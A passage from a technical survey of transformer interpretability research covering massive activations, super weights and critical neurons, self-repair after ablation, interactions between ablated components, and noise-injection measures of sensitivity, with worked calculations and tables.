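Zeroing the same number of median-sized entries did no harm, but this is a weak control because zeroing an entry of 0.2 hardly changes it. A better comparison is setting the massive activations to their mean, which removes their variation between prompts but keeps their constant part. This did no noticeable harm, while setting them to zero made the models collapse. The massive activations therefore act as a bias, like the fixed term $b$ in $y=Wx+b$.

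This conclusion applies to the values but not to their locations. In Llama-2-7B, the position of the second pair depends on where the first full stop or line break falls, which the experiment did not change.

### Super weights

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations back to individual weights. In Llama models, each neuron value $n_k$ is the product of two numbers, one of which has passed through a nonlinear function. The MLP block's last matrix, the down-projection $W$, turns these values into its output:

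$$y_j=\sum_k W_{jk}\,n_k$$

If one neuron value and the weight that multiplies it are both unusually large, their product dominates the sum, so $y_j\approx W_{jk}n_k$. Yu and colleagues therefore run a single prompt through the model and look for a layer with a spike in both the input and the output of the down-projection. In Llama-7B, this happens in layer 2 (counting from zero), at neuron 7003 and output 3968, so the weight is in column 7003 and row 3968. They zero this weight and repeat the search until the largest activations are mostly gone. They find between one and six such "super weights" per model, nearly all in early layers.

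The table shows the results for Llama-7B. The 7,000 weights in the third row were the largest in the model apart from the super weight, and some were larger than it.

| Change | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| Super weight zeroed | 35.14% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other weights zeroed | 69.22% | 6.08 |
| Super weight zeroed, massive activation restored | 50.09% | 721 |

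Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. Across 500 prompts, removing the super weight shifts probability towards common function words and punctuation, making a comma about ten times as likely.

Zeroing the super weight reduced the massive activation by 75%, which confirms that the weight causes most of it. Restoring the activation recovered a little over 40% of the lost accuracy. This figure may be too high, because two of the seven restored scores match the intact model's to the hundredth of a percentage point, which looks like a copying error. The other five recovered about 31% of their loss. Losing the massive activation therefore explains only part of the damage. The super weight also multiplies its neuron's value at every other token, which could account for some of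 the rest.

### From weight to attention sink

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, followed the effect through Llama and Qwen models. For the first token of a prompt, it goes as follows:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so each early attention block applies the same linear operation to it in every prompt. This turns its vector towards one particular direction, $s$.
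2. An early MLP block amplifies that direction. The two sets of weights feeding its key neurons are almost parallel, so each neuron multiplies a number by nearly itself. In the affected dimensions, the output is roughly $\lambda(s\cdot\tilde x)^2$, where $\tilde x$ is the normalised input and $\lambda$ is large because of unusually large down-projection weights.
3. Later blocks add hundreds of times less in these dimensions, so the spike persists until a late block adds nearly the opposite value.
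4. Before each attention block, normalisation divides the token's vector by its overall size, which now comes almost entirely from the spikes. All the other entries shrink to almost nothing.
5. The normalised vector is therefore nearly the same in every prompt, and each head computes nearly the same key and value from it.
6. In many heads, the queries of later tokens match this key better than they match the keys of ordinary words. The first token becomes an attention sink, which attracts attention whatever it means. The head then adds nearly the same vector to each later token.

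In the seven models tested, more than 98% of vocabulary entries produced a spike when placed first. Full stops and line breaks produce spikes in a similar way because some early heads make them attend mostly to themselves.

A simplified calculation shows why setting the spikes to zero does so much more damage than setting them to their mean. Llama-2-7B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. Suppose the first token has spikes of 2,557 and −1,507, their approximate averages, and every other entry has size 0.2. Ignoring the learned scale, normalisation multiplies the vector $h$ by $\sqrt{4096}/\|h\|$. The spikes become 55.1 and −32.5, and the other entries shrink to 0.004. If the larger spike rises by 141, its standard deviation, the normalised spikes are 55.9 and −31.2, so the next block receives almost the same input. Setting both spikes to zero raises the other normalised entries to 1, more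 than 200 times their usual size. The next block then receives a strong signal from the first token's content, which normally contributes very little to its input.

Attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to copy still has to attend to something. A sink gives it a harmless default. To test this account, the 2024 team trained a version of GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in every head. This version performed as well as the standard model and developed no massive activations.

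Other designs also avoid massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that, in 7-billion-parameter models trained from scratch, adding a second normalisation step after each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. Attention sinks remained about as common, and perplexity was slightly lower (9.8 against 10.1). A model trained differently may therefore never need massive activations, even if removing them can make a finished model collapse.

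The dimensions in which massive activations appear depend partly on the random seed used in training. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three versions of Pythia-410M trained from different seeds. No two versions shared any of the three dimensions with the largest activations at the sink token. In one run, these dimensions were settled after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps.

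In Qwen3-8B, the spike first appears in the MLP block of layer 6, counting from zero. Deleting this layer did a lot of damage in Garcia's experiments, possibly because it removed the spike. That damage was still far milder than the collapse of the Llama-2 models.

### Critical neurons

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for small groups of neurons instead of single weights. They added strong random noise to the embeddings of a short text 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their values changed. They then zeroed neurons in that order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold, which took between 3 and 45 neurons in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In Llama-3.3-70B, zeroing seven neurons raised perplexity from 5.4 to 3.9 million. After zeroing, that model and two others of similar size scored zero on all seven benchmarks.

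The collapse was sudden. Llama-3.2-1B has four critical neurons and a normal perplexity of 17.9:

| Neurons zeroed | Highest perplexity |
|---|---|
| Any one | 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.7 |
| Any three | 24.9 |
| All four | 1,585,571 |

Ablating neurons one at a time would have missed all four. The normalisation step may explain this, since one remaining spike might still be large enough to dominate the token's vector.

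Most critical neurons were in the down-projections of the first and last layers, where massive activations arise and disappear. Ranking neurons by the size of their response to noise also favours those with very large values. Qin and colleagues argue that critical neurons are not just outliers in scale, because the collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision. That result rules out rounding errors as the cause, but the neurons could still be the ones that produce or cancel massive activations.

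Damaged models often repeat themselves. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, scored each weight $\theta_i$ by

$$-\theta_i\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\theta_i}$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. The score estimates how quickly the loss rises as the weight shrinks towards zero. Masking about 1,500 weights with extreme scores, 0.5 in every million, brought Llama-3.2-3B close to zero on most tests. With 8,000 weights masked, Qwen3-4B answered a question about a boy named Greg sharing $20 with his siblings by repeating "Greg" endlessly. It still solved the problem when Datta and colleagues chose the same number of weights by size or gradient alone. Most of the harmful weights were in the last layers, so they are probably not the super weights found in early layers.

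Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, studied two models that describe images. LLaVA-1.5-7B produced only end-of-text markers after they zeroed five neurons in its language model. InstructBLIP withstood the loss of at least 1,000 neurons, and up to 10,500 for some kinds of image. The difference does not show that InstructBLIP is more robust, because they ranked neurons by activation alone in LLaVA and by activation times gradient in InstructBLIP. Ranking InstructBLIP's neurons differently might have revealed a much smaller set whose loss disables it.

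### Whether newer models have such points

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the published super weights in five models, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in each. In five other models, including Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-9B, zeroing the two largest down-projection weights had no measurable effect. They conclude that super weights are not universal.

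The second result does not establish this, because a super weight need not be the largest weight. Subramanian and colleagues did not search those five models for activation spikes, which is how researchers found the original super weights. Qin and colleagues did disable the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B by zeroing four neurons. Massive activations also persist in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, according to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*.

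Mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks called experts, may be less fragile. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) searched four such models for activation spikes and found candidate super weights in all of them, but only the Qwen3 model stopped producing coherent text without them. With three weights removed, it answered a question about a restaurant with a long string of asterisks. Those weights belong to experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had already identified as critical. Wesel suggests that the other models' training spreads work more evenly across experts, but did not test this. Removing the candidate weights sometimes left activation spikes in place, so those models may have critical points that the search missed.

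### Indispensable but not specific

Super weights are indispensable, because the model fails without them. But nothing suggests that they are specific to a task, in the sense that losing them harms that task much more than others.

If an experimenter removed a super weight and tested only mathematics, the weight would appear to be where the model does mathematics. A random control would not reveal the mistake, as with the universal heads, but testing other abilities would. Removing the super weight from Llama-7B lowered accuracy on all seven of Yu and colleagues' tests, which range from science questions to predicting the last word of a passage.

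Massive activations give attention heads a default target in every prompt, whether the task is arithmetic or grammar. The damaged models' output also looks like a general breakdown. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) compares damaged models with people who have aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. It treats the repetitive noise that models produce after critical neurons are removed as a machine failure, distinct from any type of aphasia.

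Retraining gives further evidence that importance and specificity are different. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 top-ranked super-weight candidates in OLMo-1B on school science questions, and accuracy fell from 60.7% to 26.3%, about chance. Training 4,096 random down-projection weights instead raised accuracy to 64.2%, but this control used only one random seed.

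## How the rest of the model compensates for a missing part

Removing some important components does little visible damage to a model, even though removing a few weights can disable it entirely. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, changes elsewhere in the model made up for most of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

### Direct and total effect

A component's direct effect is what it adds to a token's logit by itself. The final residual stream is a sum, so each component's share is easy to calculate:

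$$\mathrm{DE}_c=\frac{c\cdot w_y}{\sigma}$$

Here $c$ is the component's output, $w_y$ is the direction in the stream that raises the logit of token $y$, and $\sigma$ is the number by which the final normalisation divides. The total effect is the change in the logit when an experimenter ablates the component and lets everything after it recompute. Self-repair is the gap between the two:

$$\text{self-repair}=(\text{fall in direct effect})-(\text{fall in the logit})$$

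Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of the right answer. When an experimenter zeroes that head's output, a later head that normally adds nothing contributes 2.4.

| Heads removed | First head adds | Later head adds | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | – |
| First | 0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Later | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Self-repair is $3-0.6=2.4$. Ablating the heads one at a time would give the first head a score of 0.6 and the later head a score of zero, although ablating both together has an effect of 3.

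The gap measures compensation minus any losses in later components that used the removed head's output. If the first head's output also helped a third component add 1 logit, removing the first head would lower the logit by 1.6. Self-repair would then be 1.4, even though the later head still supplied 2.4. If the losses are larger than the compensation, self-repair is negative. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) calls this breakage when the head had been helping the right answer.

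### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, named this compensation after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that each required a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They resample-ablated one attention or MLP block at a time, using activations from 15 other prompts, and tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first.

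For most prompts and layers, ablating a block lowered the top token's logit by less than the block's direct effect. The researchers had expected at least as large a drop as the direct effect alone, since an ablation could also disrupt later layers. In one example, after they ablated the attention block in layer 18, the attention block in layer 20 contributed more than before. Most other attention blocks barely changed. Many late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top token's logit, lowered it by less.

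In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The direct effect of the ablated attention block best predicted the response at layer 23, where it accounted for 92% of the variation. Compensation came mostly from attention after early ablations and almost entirely from MLP blocks after ablations at layer 23. The earliest layers had almost no direct effect, but ablating them did a lot of damage because they affect the output mainly through later layers.

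### Single heads on ordinary text

Because removing a whole block is a drastic change and factual prompts are a narrow test, Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated single heads on ordinary text in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models with up to 7 billion parameters. For most models they used a million tokens from The Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and code. A head usually has a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so they focused on the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest.

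Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, while ablating early heads more often caused breakage. On average, the repair was incomplete. For a single head in Pythia-410M, it varied widely from token to token, and sometimes it more than made up for the missing head, so the ablated model gave the right token a higher logit than the intact model did. Another head in that model, 20.14, often had a large direct effect, but the size of that effect had no clear relation to the result of ablating the head. The researchers concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single, simple mechanism.

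### Heads that take over and heads that stop opposing

On IOI prompts, some heads take over when others are removed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight backup name movers already made a direct contribution of 0.57 before the removal, and this rose to 1.68 afterward.

To check whether this increase mattered, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backups at their normal outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This is only about half the backups' increase, perhaps because other components compensated for them in turn.

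Part of the repair comes from the negative name movers, which normally lower the logit of the correct name. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what one of them, head 10.7, does on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", which is already in the prompt. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on web text.

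On IOI prompts, heads 10.7 and 11.10 suppress the name that the name movers have just copied. When the name movers are ablated, these two heads have less to suppress, so they subtract less from the name's logit. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair by later heads to this change. The logit partly recovers because the suppression weakens, without any other head taking over the copying.

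Late MLP blocks compensate in the same way. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the measured loss is only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this effect to a few neurons. When they ablated head 30.8 in Llama-7B, over 40% of the tokens they examined had a single neuron, out of 11,008 in the last layer, that made up for at least 10% of the lost direct effect.

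The neurons that compensate change with the prompt. After an ablation in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for compensation on more than 16% of tokens. Roughly 40% of the neurons in the last layer also changed slightly, and many of those changes cancelled out, so a few strong neurons explain only part of the compensation.

### Repair by normalisation

Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no later attention head or MLP could have compensated. This model runs each layer's attention and MLP blocks in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after its last heads.

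Normalisation divides the stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to its length. A head that strongly supports the right token usually points in a similar direction to other components, so removing it shortens the stream. Dividing by the smaller number $S'$ then enlarges everything that remains. If nothing else comes after the head, the logit $z$ changes by

$$\Delta z=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)z+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

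Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by $0.30-0.51=-0.21$. This is less than half of the expected drop of 0.5, even though no other component changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. They also describe this figure as possibly 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity. They used only the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects and capped each percentage between 0 and 100, because the percentages were otherwise too extreme to interpret. They treat the result as evidence that the mechanism matters, not as a precise share.

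Normalisation explains much less of the repair in some other settings. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors fixed on IOI prompts, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, estimated that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the repair on a true-or-false task.

### Whether the replacement creates the repair

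How much the residual stream shrinks depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, normalisation enlarged the remaining logits on 91% of tokens after resample ablation, 99% after mean ablation and 100% after zero ablation. For other heads, the three methods had similar effects on the normalisation factor. Zeroing a different head in Pythia-160M sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token, so some of the measured repair is a by-product of the ablation.

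Ahmad and colleagues tested how compensation depends on the size of the disturbance. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single detail. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the preference for the right verdict. They set each of these core neurons to

$$a(\lambda)=m-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,(a'-a)$$

where $a$ is the neuron's normal value, $a'$ is its value on the opposite statement, and $m$ is the midpoint. The dose $\lambda$ is 1 at the normal value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the opposite statement's value.

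They then measured how much other units contributed to the right verdict at each dose. Most units followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

Of 81 units, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, meaning that they contribute more as the core signal weakens. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. A backup that switched on only below some threshold would not produce a straight line.

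On this scale, zeroing a neuron can be far from neutral. If its value is 6 on a true statement and 4 on the matching false one, setting it to 0 gives a dose of −5 on the true statement and +5 on the false one. Both doses greatly exaggerate the signal for "false". Setting the neuron to its mean gives a dose near 0 on average, though not for every pair.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair occurs because ablation releases an opposition that was already present, not because it recruits idle parts. This fits copy suppression and the MLP neurons well. It is less convincing for backup heads, because the same equation can describe a head that does nothing in the intact model. With $\text{own}=2.4$ and $\gamma=-2.4$, the later head in the opening example would contribute 0 at the normal dose and 2.4 at the midpoint. On IOI prompts, seven of the ten testable heads followed a straight line,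 all with negative slopes. That is evidence of a gradual response, but a negative slope alone does not show that a head opposed the answer before the ablation.

### Why models compensate at all

Nobody removes heads from a model in normal use, so the ability to withstand their removal looks like wasted capacity. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had caused this ability in GPT-2. Dropout cannot be necessary, though, because the Chinchilla model was trained without it and still compensated. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may sometimes break components by accident, which would reward robustness, but they present this as conjecture.

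Rushing and Nanda favour the idea that each layer makes a small correction to the current prediction. If one head leaves an error uncorrected, a later head capable of the same correction can make it. Some of their evidence comes from the backup name movers. On other text, these heads copy names even when nothing is missing, and they also do so when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. A head in GPT-2 Medium contributed less when Rushing and Nanda added its own output to its input, as if the correction had already been made. However, they observed informally that self-repair did not seem to compensate for missing previous token and induction heads.

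Training can produce some compensation without selecting for it. Copy suppression lowers the model's loss on ordinary text by preventing overconfident repetition, so training would favour it even if it never compensated for a missing part.

### Recovery from corrupted inputs

Models can also recover when the prompt is damaged. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers without MLP blocks only on intact number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. At test time, they replaced some numbers with 0 and checked whether the model still predicted the right next number.

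They then tested whether this recovery depended on particular heads. In one layer at a time, they made four, six or all eight heads attend equally to every position up to the current one. The table shows accuracy averaged over the model's ten layers.

| Numbers replaced | No heads ablated | Four heads | Six heads | Eight heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| 30% | 67.0% | 68.3% | 65.3% | 65.0% |
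| 50% | 22.6% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

Garg and Beck conclude that recovery does not depend on any particular group of heads within a layer. The first row supports this fairly well. If one layer's heads had been essential, ablating all eight would have lowered the average by more than nine points. But the average could still hide the effect of a layer with a modest role.

The experiment is weaker evidence about self-repair in language models. The ablated heads still copied an average of earlier tokens. Garg and Beck never ablated two layers together, so heads in different layers could have compensated for one another. They also trained the model with dropout. They studied five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters but did not ablate heads in them.

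### Effects that do not add

Ablating two components together shows whether their effects are independent. If $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the losses from removing each one and $L_{AB}$ is the loss from removing both, their interaction is

$$I=L_{AB}-L_A-L_B$$

For the two heads in the opening example, $I=3-0.6-0=2.4$. A positive value is typical of a component and its backup. In a chain, where A's output is useful only through B, removing A, B, or both might have the same effect of 3, so $I=3-3-3=-3$.

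Real models show both patterns. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found overlap. It mean-ablated five induction heads, then the rest of a larger group of connected heads, then the whole group. In the four models where the five heads mattered on their own, the two partial losses added up to far more than the loss from removing the whole group.

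The sign of the interaction between two ablations is hard to predict. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) measured three pairs, each with one attention head and one MLP block, in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. All three pairs had sizeable interactions, but no rule explained their signs.

The sign of the interaction is also hard to interpret. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) compared attention heads with important MLP neurons in medical language models. In one model, AlphaMed-8B, removing both did about 24% less damage than their separate effects would suggest. The paper describes this as redundancy, but the sign would be the same if the two parts worked in a chain, where removing either one disrupts the same process. A backup that takes over after a loss would have the opposite effect, making the combined damage greater than the separate effects suggest.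 The measurement also comes from a single run.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) measures redundancy and cooperation separately instead of combining them in one number. Among ten IOI heads, duplicate token and induction heads were the most redundant pairing, which makes sense because both mark the repeated name. Induction and S-inhibition heads cooperated most. Name movers 9.9 and 10.0 had almost no detectable effect when tested alone but had clear effects in pairs.

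Testing every combination of even two or three heads takes a lot of compute. The heads of Llama-3.1-8B form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million sets of three. Testing pairs may not be enough, since a backup head might matter only after several others are removed.

### Looking for backups after the damage

Gong and colleagues avoid this search by starting with a set of components that a researcher already considers important. They ablate each remaining head twice, once with that set working and once with it removed, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows:

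$$\text{growth}(u)=E(u\mid\text{set removed})-E(u\mid\text{set working})$$

Here $E$ measures how far ablating head $u$ shifts the model's output. GPT-2 small has 141 heads besides the three name movers in the starting set, and the method needs only two ablations for each. The difference includes interactions of every order between the head and the removed set.

They also prove that measurements on the intact model can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Both can have the same activation and gradient, and no effect when ablated, and differ only after another part of the model fails.

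On IOI prompts, Gong and colleagues' method ranked a randomly chosen backup name mover above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score based on the intact model. When they started from other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the method's figure fell to about 40%, so it was detecting backups for the name movers in particular.

The results are weaker elsewhere. The ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of head, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to an incomplete circuit always helped more than adding random heads, but it helped more than adding the next-strongest induction heads in only five.

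A simpler precaution is to report a component's direct effect alongside its total effect. This reveals compensation but misses most of what early layers do. Researchers can also hold the normalisation factor fixed or avoid zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda think partial repair is a limited problem for finding circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be wrongly included or excluded.

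## Adding noise to compare how much each part tolerates

Ahmad and colleagues could weaken a neuron's signal by controlled amounts because they knew what the neuron responded to. Noise injection doesn't require that knowledge. An experimenter increases the noise step by step to find how much the model tolerates.

### A tolerance curve for each site

The procedure is the same for a head, a layer or a group of neurons:

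1. Choose a site, such as one head's output or the residual stream after one layer, and the tokens at which to disturb it.
2. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and record the loss or another measure of performance.
3. Draw a vector $z$ with one random number per entry of the activation, each from a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scale it to the chosen strength, add it to the activation, and let the rest of the model recompute.
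4. Repeat with new draws and average the damage, because a single draw may happen to miss whatever later layers read.
5. Repeat at increasing strengths, and then at other sites.

The strength can be absolute or relative:

$$h'=h+\sigma z\qquad\text{or}\qquad h'=h+\varepsilon\,\sigma(h)\,z$$

The first form uses the same $\sigma$ at every site. The second uses $\sigma(h)$, the standard deviation of each site's activations, so $\varepsilon=0.1$ means noise a tenth as large as their usual spread.

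Each site then has a curve of damage against noise strength. Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, either the damage at a fixed strength or the critical noise, the smallest strength that pushes performance below a threshold. These two measures can rank sites differently, since one site may degrade slowly from the start while another shows no damage up to a point and then fails abruptly.

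How much a disturbance changes a layer's activations and how much damage it does are separate quantities. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) disturbed prompts with typos and similar errors instead of noise. In the two models with the most reliable measurements, restoring the normal activations tended to help least in the layers that changed most (correlations between −0.72 and −0.88). However, neighbouring layers behave so similarly that these correlations are based on the equivalent of three to five independent layers.

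### Degraded rather than removed

Unlike mean ablation, noise leaves a component's information in place but makes it harder to read. Take the toy component that outputs 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the other half, and suppose a later layer checks whether the value is above 5. After mean ablation, that layer can only guess and is wrong half the time. With noise, its error rate depends on the strength:

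| Standard deviation of the noise | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong readings | 0% | 2.3% | 15.9% | 30.9% | 46.0% |

If four neurons carry the same signal and the later layer averages them, independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 in each has the same effect as noise with a standard deviation of 1 in a single neuron. Tolerance therefore depends on both how far apart the signal's values are and how many copies of it exist, and a noise sweep does not distinguish these two factors.

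Noise also makes the activation vector longer. If the noise is as large as the residual stream's own entries, the vector becomes about $\sqrt2$ times as long, so the next normalisation step shrinks the original signal to about 71% of its usual size. Heavy noise can therefore push a model off-distribution, as a crude ablation can.

A computation can tolerate noise well and still be incorrect. In *False Fixed Points*, Okutomi (2025) added noise to the input embeddings of three models and found that confidently wrong answers were not systematically more sensitive to it than confidently correct ones.

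### Why random noise measures average sensitivity

For small noise, a short calculation gives the expected damage. Suppose the loss $L$ is a smooth function of the activation $h$. A small disturbance $\delta$ changes it by approximately

$$L(h+\delta)-L(h)\approx g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, with entries $H_{ij}=\partial^2L/\partial h_i\partial h_j$. Now set $\delta=\sigma z$ and average over draws. The first term averages to zero because each $z_i$ is as likely to be negative as positive. In the second term, the average of $z_iz_j$ is 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, so only the diagonal of $H$ remains:

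$$\mathbb E[L(h+\sigma z)]-L(h)\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_iH_{ii}=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

The expected damage is half the noise variance times the trace of $H$. The trace is the sum of the loss's curvature along any complete set of perpendicular directions, so random noise measures average sensitivity. Consider two components with 1,000 dimensions each. The first has a curvature of 100 in a single direction and 0 in all others, and the second has a curvature of 0.1 in every direction. Both have a trace of 100, so random noise does the same expected damage to both. A disturbance of the same length as the noise, but aimed along the first component's sensitive direction, would do 1,000 times as much damage. The next section covers such directions.

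The trace can be negative, so noise sometimes lowers the loss on a particular prompt. Noise cannot lower the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, because that divergence is zero without noise and never negative.

Under this formula, doubling the noise strength should quadruple the damage, so experimenters can use this relationship to test whether the noise is small enough for the approximation. If they add independent noise at two sites, the terms that link the sites average to zero, and the expected damage is the sum of the separate effects. Small independent noise in a head and its backup would therefore not reveal that one can compensate for the other.

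### Heads' outputs and MLP neurons

Liu (2026), in *Depth Registers Unlock W4A4 on SwiGLU*, compared two sites inside each layer of three models with 300 million parameters. One was the joined outputs of the attention heads, just before the matrix $W_O$ mixes them. The other was the MLP neuron values, just before the down-projection. Liu scaled the noise to the spread of each entry and added it in all 20 layers at once. The table shows the increase in loss, in nats, averaged over the three models:

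| Relative noise | Attention site | MLP site | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0018 | 0.0049 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.0073 | 0.020 | 2.7 |

Doubling the noise roughly quadrupled the damage at both sites, as the formula predicts, although Liu describes the damage at the attention site as growing almost linearly with the noise. The MLP site was more sensitive, which Liu links to the multiplication that produces each neuron value in these models. But the noise entered after that multiplication, so the multiplication in the same layer could not have amplified it.

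A simpler explanation is that the MLP site is wider. It has 2,752 entries and the attention site has 1,024, which is also a ratio of 2.7. The expected damage is a sum over entries, and the wider site receives more noise in total. Per entry, the two sites were about equally sensitive.

The sweep helps explain what happens when engineers round a model's numbers to save memory. Rounding all weights and activations to 4 bits raised the perplexity of Liu's baseline model from 23.6 to 1,727. Leaving the down-projection unrounded lowered the loss by 0.88 nats, while leaving $W_O$ unrounded lowered it by only 0.06. That 15-fold gap is much larger than the 2.7-fold gap in sensitivity, so most of it probably comes from larger rounding errors at the down-projection, where a few extreme values force coarse rounding of all the others.

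### Layers with larger activations

Absolute noise misleads when sites differ in scale. Suppose layer B carries the same information as layer A in activations $c$ times as large, and the next block normalises its input, so the extra size has no effect. Then $L_B(h)=L_A(h/c)$, and differentiating twice gives

$$\mathrm{tr}(H_B)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H_A)}{c^2}$$

If $c$ is 8, the same absolute noise does 1/64 as much damage in layer B, so the layer seems to tolerate eight times as much noise even though its information is no more robust. With relative noise, the noise variance in layer B is $c^2$ times as large, which cancels the $1/c^2$ reduction in damage.

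Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, found this problem while studying linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. The probes distinguished sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from neutral ones such as "She greeted the woman" at 37 points in the early training of OLMo-2 1B. Their average accuracy reached about 94% by step 4,000 and barely changed over the next 32,000 steps. Critical noise, defined here as the smallest $\sigma$ that brought accuracy below 60%, fell from 18.3 to 4.7 over the same period. Late layers also appeared up to 14.7 times as robust as early ones.

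Most of this pattern came from differences in activation size. The typical activation rose from about 0.13 in the early layers to 1.0 in the late ones, so noise of 0.1 was 77% of the typical size in early layers and 10% in late ones. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the activations in every layer to the same size, late layers tolerated only about twice as much noise as early ones, and average critical noise stayed nearly flat during training (13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at the end). The factor of two is uncertain because neighbouring noise strengths in the sweep differed by a factor of about three. These results measure how much noise the probes tolerate, not how much the model does, because the noise was added to saved activations and never passed through later layers.

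Comparing different models at the same layer reduces the effect of activation scale but does not remove it. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned three copies of an early OLMo-2 1B checkpoint, one on fables and fairy tales, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on writings by Darwin. Probe accuracy ended at 74–75% in all three. The copy trained on repeated statements had the lowest critical noise, but its activations were also about 10% smaller. Correcting for scale removed about two-thirds of the gap in critical noise, and the remainder was only just distinguishable from zero.

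Relative noise can also mislead, because a few massive activations can dominate the standard deviation. In Llama-2-7B, the two massive activations at the first token of a short sentence would raise the standard deviation of the whole layer to about 15. Noise at $\varepsilon=0.1$ would then have a standard deviation of 1.5, more than seven times the size of a typical activation. Computing the standard deviation separately for each dimension, as Liu did, confines the large noise to the few dimensions that contain massive activations.

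### One layer or a block of layers

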